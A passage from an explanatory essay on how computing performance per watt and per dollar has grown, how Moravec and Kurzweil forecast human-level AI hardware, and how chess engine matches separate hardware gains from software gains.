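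Coyle and Hampton date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. In their data, the speed at which a processor runs a single job grew more slowly from about 2005, while the number of jobs it could finish in a given time kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015. Processor performance rose about a hundredfold between 2000 and 2022, whereas doubling the number of transistors every two years would have increased that number about 2,000-fold.

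This gap affects estimates of how much chips contributed to computing. In *Towards quantification of the Role of Materials Innovation in overall Technological Development* (2010), Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, compared two growth rates for 1965 to 2005. Transistors per chip grew by about 42% a year and MIPS per dollar by about 50%, so he credited chips with 84% of the progress. That figure assumes that more transistors bring proportionally more speed per dollar. The assumption was reasonable while Dennard scaling lasted, which was most of that period, but for later years it would badly overstate how much additional transistors have helped a single job.

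### Computations per kilowatt-hour

Koomey and colleagues measured computing per unit of electricity by dividing the calculations a machine can do in an hour at full load by the electricity it uses in that hour. They took speeds from Nordhaus's list of computers and added 36 machines. They left out any computer whose power use nobody had measured, because guessing it would have introduced more error than converting speeds between benchmarks.

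Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from ENIAC in 1946 to the machines of 2009, a roughly trillionfold gain. This trend is now known as Koomey's law. Efficiency doubled even faster, every 1.35 years, between 1946 and 1958, when computers ran on vacuum tubes. Shrinking transistors therefore can't explain the whole trend. Designers of tube machines wanted to save power mainly because heat made tubes unreliable.

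Koomey later re-examined the data and found that after 2000 the doubling time for energy efficiency had lengthened to a little over two and a half years. The top system in the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, improved at a similar rate, from about 7 billion FLOP a second per watt in mid-2015 to about 73 billion in 2025. That is a doubling roughly every three years. The ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't measure the energy that AI developers save by using less precise numbers.

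In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers that switch by moving electrons could in theory become 10¹¹ times as efficient as those of the day. By 2009 the industry had achieved a factor of 4 × 10⁴, or 4.6 of the 11 orders of magnitude. If efficiency has doubled every 2.6 to 3 years since then, the total would have reached between 6.2 and 6.5 orders of magnitude by 2025. That would leave a further gain of roughly 35,000- to 60,000-fold, enough for four or five more decades at the recent pace if engineers can sustain it. Feynman's figure is a physical limit and doesn't show how hard the remaining gains will be to achieve.

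People can use a gain in efficiency to do the same task with less energy or to do more with the same energy. Koomey and colleagues expected mobile sensors mostly to save energy and laptops mostly to gain performance. Buyers of desktop PCs also chose performance. The speed of a PC doubled every 1.45 years from 1981 to 2009, which roughly cancelled the gain in efficiency. The number of PCs in use also grew more than fiftyfold between 1985 and 2008, but laptops, flat screens and power-saving standards held down electricity use.

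The measure also applies only to computers running at full load. Typical business servers approach full load 5% to 15% of the time, so a computer that wastes power while idle can score well and still be expensive to run.

### Measuring by function

Transistor counts can't be used to compare a chip with a punch card. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, describe a method for such comparisons that they first applied to information technology in 2006. They classify a technology by what it acts on (matter, energy or information) and by what it does, such as storing, transporting or transforming. A battery stores energy, and a telephone cable transports information. They measure progress as growth in output per unit of a scarce input, such as volume, mass, time or money.

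The six measures for information were storage per unit of volume, transmission speed, calculations per second, and each of these per dollar. The storage series runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. The calculation series starts with mechanical calculators and ends with chips. Most of the series cover more than a century, and they include only machines that set a record.

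Information technologies improved by 19% to 37% a year and energy technologies by 3% to 13%. Which technology leads can depend on the input it is measured against, such as weight or money. By 2005 the best lithium batteries stored far more energy per kilogram than lead-acid batteries, but no other battery had overtaken lead-acid on energy per dollar.

Koh and Magee fitted a constant rate to each series. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues reanalysed the information data and rejected a constant rate for all six measures, because doubling times had shrunk. The rates of 19% to 37% therefore average slower early progress and faster late progress. Nagy and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rates rose smoothly or jumped at some date. One of their smooth curves reaches infinite performance in a finite time, which is physically impossible,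 so it can't hold indefinitely.

The long series also bear on why Moore's forecast held up so well. Koomey and colleagues say it was partly self-fulfilling, since engineers treated it as a target. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, argues instead that Moore had unknowingly extended a 50-year-old trend in calculation, and that more than 40 other measures of technology improved exponentially without any famous forecast. Those measures are good evidence that steady progress doesn't require a forecast, but Moore's may still have helped chip makers and their suppliers coordinate. The 50-year trend is also open to dispute, because Nordhaus found very little progress before the 1940s.

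Magee, Anuraag Singh and Giorgio Triulzi later estimated rates of improvement for 1,757 technologies from patents filed between 1976 and 2015. The think tank ITIF (2020) reports that the estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical skin treatments to 288.8% for software that manages computer networks, and that more than 60% of technologies improved by less than 12.5% a year. These rates are inferred from patents rather than measured from performance, so the extremes should be read with caution.

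Koh and Magee state that function in this sense leaves out total output and economic effects. It also leaves out what the information is for, so a gigabyte of medical scans counts the same as a gigabyte of junk mail. A series measured in MIPS, like Nordhaus's index, doesn't capture the gains from better programs.

### When smaller means more capable

Moore noted in 1965 that some military systems could meet their size and weight limits only with integrated circuits. A room-sized computer of the same speed would have been useless for those jobs. A comparison with the Cray-1, a supercomputer first delivered in 1976, shows how much computers have shrunk since then. The figures here are approximate, and the prices are not adjusted for inflation.

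| | Cray-1 (1976) | High-end phone (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 160 million FLOP a second | 2 trillion FLOP a second |
| Price | $8 million | $1,000 |
| Mass | 5 tonnes | 200 grams |
| Power | 115 kilowatts | 5 watts |

The phone does about 300 million times as many operations per unit of energy as the Cray. Part of the difference comes from the phone using 32-bit numbers where the Cray used 64-bit ones, and a phone can hold its peak speed only briefly before it gets too hot.

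Portable machines have changed almost as much. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* compares the Osborne Executive, a portable computer from 1982, with the 2007 iPhone. The Osborne had nearly 500 times the volume, weighed 100 times as much, and cost about ten times as much after adjusting for inflation, and its clock ran at about a hundredth of the speed. Clock speed per litre therefore rose about 50,000-fold in 25 years.

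A phone also does many things that the Cray-1 couldn't. One way to sort them by cause is to imagine adding the missing part or program to the Cray.

| Use | Main cause | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in a pocket, away from a socket | Shrinkage | A light battery |
| Calls and internet access on the move | Radios and a network of masts | Small, efficient chips |
| Taking photographs and video | Image sensor and lens | Memory, compression software |
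| Finding one's position on a map | Satellite receiver and satellites | Mapping software |
| Transcribing and translating speech | Software trained on large amounts of data | Far more memory than the Cray had |

Shrinking computers adds to frontier capability when a task limits the machine's size, weight or power use. In 1976, a Cray-1 could do the arithmetic needed to find its position from satellite signals, but nobody could have built a pocket navigator at any price. Shrinking ENIAC onto a chip added no frontier capability, because the chip only repeated the old machine's calculations.

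The causes overlap, since image sensors and radio circuits are chips that also benefited from smaller transistors. Batteries contributed much less. Magee estimates that they improve by about 4% a year, which compounds to a factor of 2.6 over the 24 years in which computations per kilowatt-hour rose 40,000-fold.

Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, found that the best wireless transmission speed grew by 5% a year from 1895 to 1979 and by 51% a year afterwards, in logarithmic rates. They attribute the change to the cellular network, which divides a region into small areas so that many users can share the same frequencies. The amount of data that fit into a given band of frequencies rose by a steady 15% a year, mostly through better signal encoding. A phone with a 2007 processor and a 1979 radio could have played music and games but would have taken unreasonably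 long to load a web page.

The chip industry's planners came to see transistor density as too narrow a measure. ITRS's *System Integration* (2015), part of the industry's technology roadmap, added measures of whole systems, such as memory bandwidth and the number of sensors, because these were needed for mobile devices and data centres.

According to Bell's law, proposed by the computer engineer Gordon Bell, cheaper and smaller parts make a new class of computer possible about once a decade. Each class, such as minicomputers, personal computers or smartphones, has its own software, networks and users. The law covers when a new class will become affordable, but not what people will do with it.

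## Computing power per $1,000 as a forecast of machine intelligence

Nordhaus took his comparison between computers and the human brain from Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing a brain does and when that much computing would cost $1,000. He concluded that computers suitable for humanlike robots would arrive in the 2020s. His predictions about prices and about what people would manage to do with the hardware have not been equally accurate.

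### From a retina to a brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and programmers had written software that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements in about a million small patches of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.

retina = 1,000,000 patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

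brain = 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

The factor of 100,000 is roughly how many times larger the brain is than the retina. The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers can find equally efficient programs for it.

Other ways of scaling up give very different totals. Anders Sandberg, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That ratio would lower the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, though Sandberg wrote, apparently by mistake, that the estimate would rise. By counting signals between groups of cells in the cortex, he got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one, so volume is a better guide than the number of cells. The highest total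 is 10,000 times the lowest. Even if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a gain of that size takes 20 years.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one. Matching Deep Blue at chess would therefore take an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec took this as support because he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much computing power, one third might have seemed just as plausible.

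The largest supercomputers of 1998 could perform a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec didn't expect anyone to use such a machine to imitate one person, because human labor was plentiful and inexpensive. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once the computers serving as their brains cost about $1,000.

Moravec (1999) reports in *Rise of the Robots* that an Apple laptop costing $1,600 in late 1999 did about 500 MIPS. That is about 310 MIPS per $1,000, so reaching 100 million MIPS per $1,000 takes a little over 18 doublings. He writes that computing power per dollar doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Starting from the laptop, computers would reach the target in 2018 at the fastest of these rates, 2027 at the middle one and 2036 at the slowest. His forecast that they would reach it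 in the 2020s therefore allowed for some slowdown in progress.

### The assumption about software

This arithmetic doesn't show that a computer as powerful as a brain would be intelligent. For that, Moravec relied on the further premise that AI improves at the rate its researchers get faster hardware. His main evidence was 30 years of work on robot vision.

| Computer speed | What robot vision can do |
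|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles do |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is partly an extrapolation. Programs that found objects in clutter took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so a computer a thousand times as fast should take about four seconds. Moravec argued that machine reading had followed a similar path. Programs that could read most printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and ones that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared above 100 MIPS.

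The premise also explained why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, because budgets shrank about as fast as prices. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) traces the decline in budgets from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and machines began to recognise speech and drive across the country.

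The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that this evidence was selective. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they expected limited computing power to hold them back. They had chosen problems that seemed to need a lot of encoded knowledge, and faster hardware would not necessarily help solve those. Hanson also asked whether Moravec's logic implied that it would be best to fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

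Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, and the cost of computing halves every year, so each has 100 million MIPS in year 20. If their funder keeps only 125 of them and spends the savings on hardware, those researchers reach that level in year 17. If only ten remain, they reach it in year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could do enough trial and error to find the right programs by then. This is a large concession, because it means progress also depends on how many things researchers try, which a price series doesn't measure.

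Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, called speed one necessary condition among several. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which achieved little although its organisers had emphasised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform. Moravec replied that a human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, whereas the early AI researchers had been short of computing power by a factor of a hundred million. His reply is a good argument that 1 MIPS was too little, but it leaves open whether 100 million MIPS would be enough.

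### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast from a more general theory. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technological progress is exponential and that people underestimate it because they expect the future to resemble the past. He regards technology as an evolutionary process in which the time between important advances keeps shrinking. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, published in Scientific American, he wrote that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time of writing.

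Kurzweil expected the computing capacity of one human brain to cost $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037, according to the blog post *Ray Kurzweil* (A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way, 2004). He expected the capacity of the whole human race to cost $1,000 in 2049 and one cent in 2059. The price drop takes 14 years for one brain and ten for the human race, so the implied doubling time for computing power per dollar shrinks from ten months to seven.

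Moravec's forecast depended only on prices continuing to fall at about the pace of recent decades, while Kurzweil's later dates depend on the decline continuing to speed up. So far, it has not kept speeding up. The price of a computation halved every 11 months in the fastest decade in Nordhaus's data, and Epoch AI's figures for AI chips imply that it now halves about every 21 months.

In a 2005 book, Kurzweil put the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected engineers to develop the software for intelligent machines by scanning the brain and working out how its parts function. Moravec expected companies to develop it by trial and error as they competed to sell better robots, which would first have the abilities of a lizard, then of a mouse, a monkey and a human.

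### Faster machines, same programs

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, accepted that computing power would keep getting cheaper but rejected the trend as a forecast of machine intelligence. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) wrote that a computer a million times as fast as his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, but that programmers didn't seem able to write much better software as machines improved. His laptop took an hour to index its files for searching in 1990, and his far faster laptop in 2000 took all night.

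Lanier gave several reasons. In many programs, the work grows faster than the data. If it grows with the square of the number of files, for example, a computer 100 times as fast can handle only ten times as many files in the same time. Disk capacity had also grown faster than read speeds. Large programs accumulate old code that later programmers have to work around, and a small fault can bring down the whole system, a weakness he called brittleness. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without intellectual advances that nobody could foresee.

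Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument*, an essay on the website Edge, that software is slow because users keep asking it to do more, and that faster machines would soon eliminate the delays if they stopped. He invited Lanier to try a day's work on a 15-year-old computer, and cited the software that lands aircraft as a complex program that hardly ever fails.

Kurzweil was right about the indexing. Lanier had many more files than in 1990, and the cost of indexing the old ones had certainly fallen. Lanier's complaint that programming techniques had not kept up was also too broad, since the mathematician Martin Grötschel later found that better algorithms had sped up one planning problem even more than better hardware had. But indexing files quickly doesn't bring a computer any closer to understanding them, and Kurzweil's only answer to that was his plan to copy the brain's methods.

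In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized that plan and disputed Kurzweil's date of about 2045 for the singularity, the point after which machines surpass all human abilities and the future becomes impossible to predict. They argued that reaching it would take more intelligent software, not just faster machines running the software of 2011. To write that software, in their view, people would first need to understand human cognition, which scientists had barely begun to do.

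They expected that understanding to come slowly, because of what they called the complexity brake: the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and the more complicated theories they need to go further. Neuroscience also advances irregularly, with long periods of laboratory work between unpredictable insights. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lists three ways researchers could get the software. They could understand the brain, duplicate it or build something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves considered all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objects that they gave no measure of how fast each field was moving. Even if progress was slow and much remained to be done, 34 years might be enough.

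Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book (the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011, reproduces much of his reply). They had objected that a trend is not a law of nature. He answered that technology is like a gas, whose overall behaviour is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. When one way of building computers reaches its limits, engineers find another, as they did when they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors. He was defending the price trend, which was the lesser part of their objection.

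Kurzweil's answer on complexity was more relevant. The genome contains the brain's design, which he estimated at tens of millions of bytes, far too few to specify 100 trillion connections one by one. The brain must therefore consist largely of repeated patterns. This limits how much there is to discover but not how hard it is to find, since even a ten-character password, only ten bytes long, can take centuries to guess.

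### The price of 100 million MIPS

Chip makers now quote speeds in FLOP, so checking Moravec's price forecast means converting his target. There is no fixed exchange rate, because an instruction may add two fractions but may also just move a number from one place to another. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that computers roughly follow this relation:

millions of FLOP per second = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

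The formula converts 100 million MIPS to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Its exponent is below 1, so a computer with ten times the MIPS typically performs only about eight times as many FLOP per second.

In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, written for AI Impacts, Grace (2015) used this conversion to check the forecast. Moravec's graph implied a 2015 price of about $1 per billion FLOP per second, and the actual price was about $3. A computer that matched his estimate of the brain's computing power therefore cost about $90,000, or $3 per hour of use. Grace estimated that prices fell tenfold about every four years, which would bring the cost to $1,000 in about 2023.

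Graphics cards reached the target slightly sooner. Nvidia's RTX 3080, released in September 2020 at $699, has a peak speed of about 30 trillion FLOP a second. Counting one instruction as one FLOP raises the target to 100 trillion. The RTX 5090 reached that in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. These prices leave out the rest of the computer, shops often charged more, and few programs run at peak speed. Even so, Moravec's forecast for the price of processing power was remarkably good given that he made it more than 20 years ahead.

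The forecast would have failed without graphics chips. In the 1998 exchange, Moravec mentioned graphics hardware as a useful addition to ordinary processors, but thought the advantage of such special-purpose chips might not last. An Apple laptop that cost $1,099 in 2008 did about 10,000 MIPS. If laptops had then followed the steepest of Coyle and Hampton's price trends for ordinary processors, the same money would have bought about 130,000 MIPS in 2022, roughly 1/750 of what the forecast required.

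Moravec's forecast was more clearly wrong about memory. He estimated that the brain stores 100 million megabytes, one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections, and he expected cheap machines of the 2020s to have the necessary memory as well as the speed. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of his estimate for the brain.

The result also depends on Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations a second for the brain. The RTX 5090 supplies about a hundredth of that. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for simulating a brain in detail range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP a second, and Grace calculated that this much computing would have cost between $100,000 and $1 trillion an hour in 2015.

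Moravec later became less optimistic. In 2008, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that a typical PC was still 10,000 times too weak and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, until some time between 2028 and 2038. He also said that the computers used in robots had stopped getting cheaper and had become more powerful instead. Grace suggests he meant that cost reductions had abated since 1990, but the context does not support that reading. Computing power per dollar had nevertheless grown more slowly. Between his two Apple laptops, of 1999 and 2008, it doubled about every 20 months, compared with every 12 in the 1990s.

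Moravec's earlier forecast, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), was badly wrong. He judged that AI researchers' computers were about a million times too slow, and that within ten years a million dollars would buy enough computing to match a human. That required the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in a decade, but in Nordhaus's series it fell about ninefold between 1975 and 1985. Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain was also about a hundred times lower than his 1998 estimate, so even a correct price forecast would have given a date he later considered far too early.

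### What people built with the hardware

If hardware were all that mattered, humanlike machines should have appeared well before the 2020s. In late 2006, the world's fastest supercomputer was already about nine times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain. Grace estimates that computing on that scale became cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour in about 2009. Yet nobody had a program that could use it to do a person's job. Moravec could fairly answer that physicists, rather than AI researchers, had the supercomputers.

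Moravec's predictions about robots with the minds of simpler animals are a better test, because the hardware for them was cheap. In 2008 he predicted that by 2010 robots with 20,000 MIPS and roughly the mind of a lizard would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. A few high-end desktop computers already did 50,000 MIPS, but the robots did not arrive. Moravec had written that his assumption would be wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skills once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. Robots still could not do the housework he described when they had enough computing power to match a lizard.

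AI models in 2026 can converse on almost any subject, write large programs and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Moravec's date for machines with such abilities looks good, but the abilities do not seem to have arrived in the order he predicted. He expected robots to master movement and perception first, and to reason in general terms only in the last stage, at 100 million MIPS. In 2023 chatbots were writing essays and computer code, but no robot on sale could tidy a house.

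The way people built these models also counts against some of the critics. Engineers trained very large programs on very large amounts of data. They didn't first come to understand human cognition scientifically, which Allen and Greaves had thought necessary, and they didn't copy the brain's methods from scans, as Kurzweil had expected. Allen and Greaves were still right that the software of 2011 would not have become intelligent on faster machines, and Lanier was right that progress would need new ideas. Moravec came closer than the others when he wrote in 1998 that learning would matter more as computers grew, and that big computers "at the factory" would train programs for smaller machines to run.

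Moravec greatly underestimated how powerful the biggest computers would be, suggesting that they might have 1,000 times the power of the machine in a robot. The largest training runs of 2023 used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A $1,000 machine of the kind he forecast, at 3 × 10¹³ FLOP a second, would need over 10,000 years to do the same arithmetic, and a machine 1,000 times as powerful would need more than ten years. *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page on the debate about his forecast, attributes a broader criticism to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: nobody would conclude that an artificial mind must run on about 20 watts because the brain does, so it is unclear why the brain's processing power should be a better guide.

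The $1,000 threshold turned out to be the weakest part of the argument. Moravec thought it would be a waste to use a $20 million computer to make one artificial human. When another commentator, David Villa, proposed spending that much, Moravec replied that the real cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people saw the need. AI companies now spend sums of that size on a single model because they can serve millions of customers with copies of it. Moravec had made the point about copying in the same paper but did not apply it to the price.

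Capable AI therefore arrived at about the time he predicted, but companies built it with tens of thousands of chips that each cost far more than $1,000, so the date did not follow from his price curve. His premise holds up better, since it concerns the hardware that researchers have access to, whoever pays for it. Since 2010, the abilities of AI models have grown along with the computing used to train the largest of them. Over the same years, researchers also invented new training methods and collected far more data, and all of these could have contributed. Measuring the hardware's contribution requires running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones, as researchers have done with chess.

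## Chess and weather forecasting: what faster machines and better programs each contributed

Chess is a good test case for separating the contribution of faster machines from that of better programs. The task has stayed the same since programmers first took it up in the 1950s, every game has a clear result, and many old programs still run on modern processors. The history of weather forecasting or oil exploration is harder to rerun, and studies of those fields rely mostly on correlations.

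### The Elo scale

Chess organisations rate players on a scale devised by Arpad Elo. A player's expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half, depends only on the difference in rating, x. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

Two players with equal ratings can each expect to score 50% of the points in their games. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score 76%, and one rated 400 points higher can expect 91%. Masters are rated about 2,200 and grandmasters 2,500 or more. The human record is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Stockfish, a free program that volunteers keep improving, was rated about 3,550 in 2021.

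A chess rating depends on the group of players it was measured against. As *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out, a rating of 1,800 among chess programs doesn't mean the same as 1,800 among people. Games between versions of one program also exaggerate progress. Stockfish 13 was 631 points above Stockfish 3 in the developers' tests, but only 379 points above on a list that includes many other programs.

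### Why ratings rise with the logarithm of computing

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores each position it reaches. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so looking one ply (a move by one side) further ahead would multiply the number of positions by 30 to 40. Alpha-beta search reduces that multiplier to about six by skipping moves that cannot affect the program's choice.

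In the late 1970s Ken Thompson had copies of his chess program Belle play each other at different search depths and found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. If a ply takes six times as much computing, each tenfold increase in computing adds about 1.3 plies, or 257 points.

Exponential growth in computing power should therefore make chess ratings rise at a steady rate. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) explains the ratings of the best programs this way. They rose from about 1,500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3,200 in 2011, or roughly 38 points a year.

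For any single program, the line eventually bends. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong who writes as Hippke measured the bend in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) by making Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, play against copies of itself that had half as much time. These are some of the results:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost from the row above |
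|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

Each row has a sixteenth of the computing of the row above. That reduction lowers a slow machine's rating by about nine times as many points as a fast one's. The exact figures are uncertain, because Hippke played as few as 100 games at some steps, but other programs show the same pattern. Regan suggests that chess ratings may have a ceiling. If today's best programs can draw even a small share of their games against a perfect opponent, the Elo formula limits how far above them any rating can go.

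### Two matches

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches between an old program and a new one.

- In the old-level match, the old program runs on the hardware of its own day, and the experimenter looks for the least computing with which the new program can beat it.
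- In the new-level match, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter looks for how much computing the old program needs to compete with it.

Suppose the new program wins the old-level match with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware in the new-level match. Software has then become 100 times as efficient at the old standard of play and 10,000 times as efficient at the new one. Christiano attributes the extra factor of 100 to adaptation.

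The software's contribution looks small in one match and large in the other, even though the hardware speedup is the same in both. At the old level of computing power, the new program can search only a few positions, which limits what any method can achieve, and its programmers designed it for more computation. At the new level, the old program has to make up the whole difference by searching more positions, and each additional position helps less.

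This is the index-number problem again, because the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the task used to measure it. Hardware tends to look more important if the task is an old one, beating a champion chess program from 1995, and software does if the task is a new one, playing at the level of 2020.

Christiano later roughly estimated that Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 computer world championship with about a fiftieth of the computing used by Fritz, the winner, while twenty years of hardware progress had cut the cost of the winning computation by far more than a thousandfold. He thought software mattered much more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because a faster machine would hardly bring Fritz to that level.

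### Old programs on new machines

Hippke's earlier *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a desktop PC from 1994. The later experiment moved the date to 1997 because Hippke replaced estimates based on MIPS with measurements of how fast Stockfish ran on old processors. Kasparov lost that year to Deep Blue, which used 480 special-purpose chess chips, but an ordinary PC running Stockfish would have been enough. PC programs did not reach that level on contemporary hardware until about 2006.

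To answer Christiano, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), a good home processor ran Stockfish eight times as fast in 2021 as in 2013. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing raised its rating by 189 points, which is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on the list with many programs, or 30% of the 631-point gap in the developers' tests. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less.

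A comparison over about 25 years gave hardware a smaller share of the improvement. Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s, lost all of its first 1,000 games against Stockfish on a modern computer. In an experiment on a rented server, it eventually drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and won none, which puts it about 940 points behind. Rebel's rating on a 1994 PC was 2,415, and Stockfish's on the server was 3,630. Giving Rebel about 200 times as much computing therefore closed 274 points of the 1,215-point gap, or 23%.

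The 23% is rough because the ratings come from different lists. As expected, it is lower than the figure for eight years. An old program gains less from each further increase in computing, so hardware alone closes a smaller share of the gap over a longer interval.

The two programs were evenly matched when Rebel searched 16 million positions per move and Stockfish 13 searched 20,000, a ratio of 800. If Rebel kept gaining 274 points for every 200-fold increase in computing, it would need tens of millions of times as much to make up the remaining 940 points and match Stockfish 13 at full speed. That is probably an underestimate, because the gains would probably shrink. Almost any figure from about 50 to many millions is therefore defensible for how much chess software has improved since the 1990s, depending on the standard of play chosen.

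Albert Silver, a writer at the chess publisher ChessBase, ran a simpler test after hearing two strong players claim that faster computers explained all the recent progress. He matched Komodo 8, running on a phone, against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program of 2006, running on a desktop PC about 50 times as fast (Silver 2014, *Komodo 8*). Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games are too few to estimate a ratio, and ChessBase sells Komodo, but the result is hard to reconcile with the players' claim. One reader objected that a program written in 2006 might not make good use of a 2014 processor.

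Ratios of computing are a more reliable measure of hardware and software progress than shares of Elo points. The Stockfish project's *Useful data* compares versions 14 and 17, released about three years apart. In ten-second games, version 17 was 165 points stronger with one set of starting positions and 108 points stronger with another. But with either set, version 14 needed roughly five to seven times as much thinking time to match version 17.

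Using a formula to convert Elo points into computing power is less accurate than playing the match. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) treats every 99 points as a doubling of software efficiency. For Stockfish 3 and 13, this gives a factor of 14 or 83, depending on which of the two rating gaps one uses, while Hippke's match gave 32.

### How much of the progress is adaptation

Adaptation seems to have been small over the eight years from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13. When Hippke slowed the new version down, the ratio was about 27, close to the 32 from speeding the old one up, though the 27 is based on only ten games.

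Other comparisons show a stronger effect. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time to match version 17 in 10-second games, but about 16 times as much in 60-second games. The newer program's advantage grows with the available computing power, as expected from Christiano's third source of progress.

In 2020, the developers of Stockfish replaced its hand-written rules for judging a position with a small neural network. Marco Meloni tested Stockfish 13 with and without the network in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*. When the program could search fewer than about 700 positions per move, as it would on a slow enough computer, the network was no better than the old rules. With very large searches, the network gave the same playing strength from a sixteenth as many positions. Each position took about twice as long, so the program needed about an eighth of the time.

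New programs also depend on new machines for memory. Chess programs store positions they have already examined, and old PCs had little room for them. But the Stockfish project found that cutting this store from 64 megabytes to one lowered the program's rating by only about 48 points in sixty-second games. That is small compared with the differences of hundreds of points in the long comparisons. A neural network, however, may not fit on a very old computer at all.

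The matches also don't count the computing used to develop the new program. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by playing large numbers of games on computers lent by volunteers, and training the neural network took more computing still. A modern program running on an old PC still benefits from that earlier computing. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that would have taken too much computing to produce in the old program's day, or at least to measure its effect. Without that correction, some of the improvement attributed to software is due to the hardware used during development.

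### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

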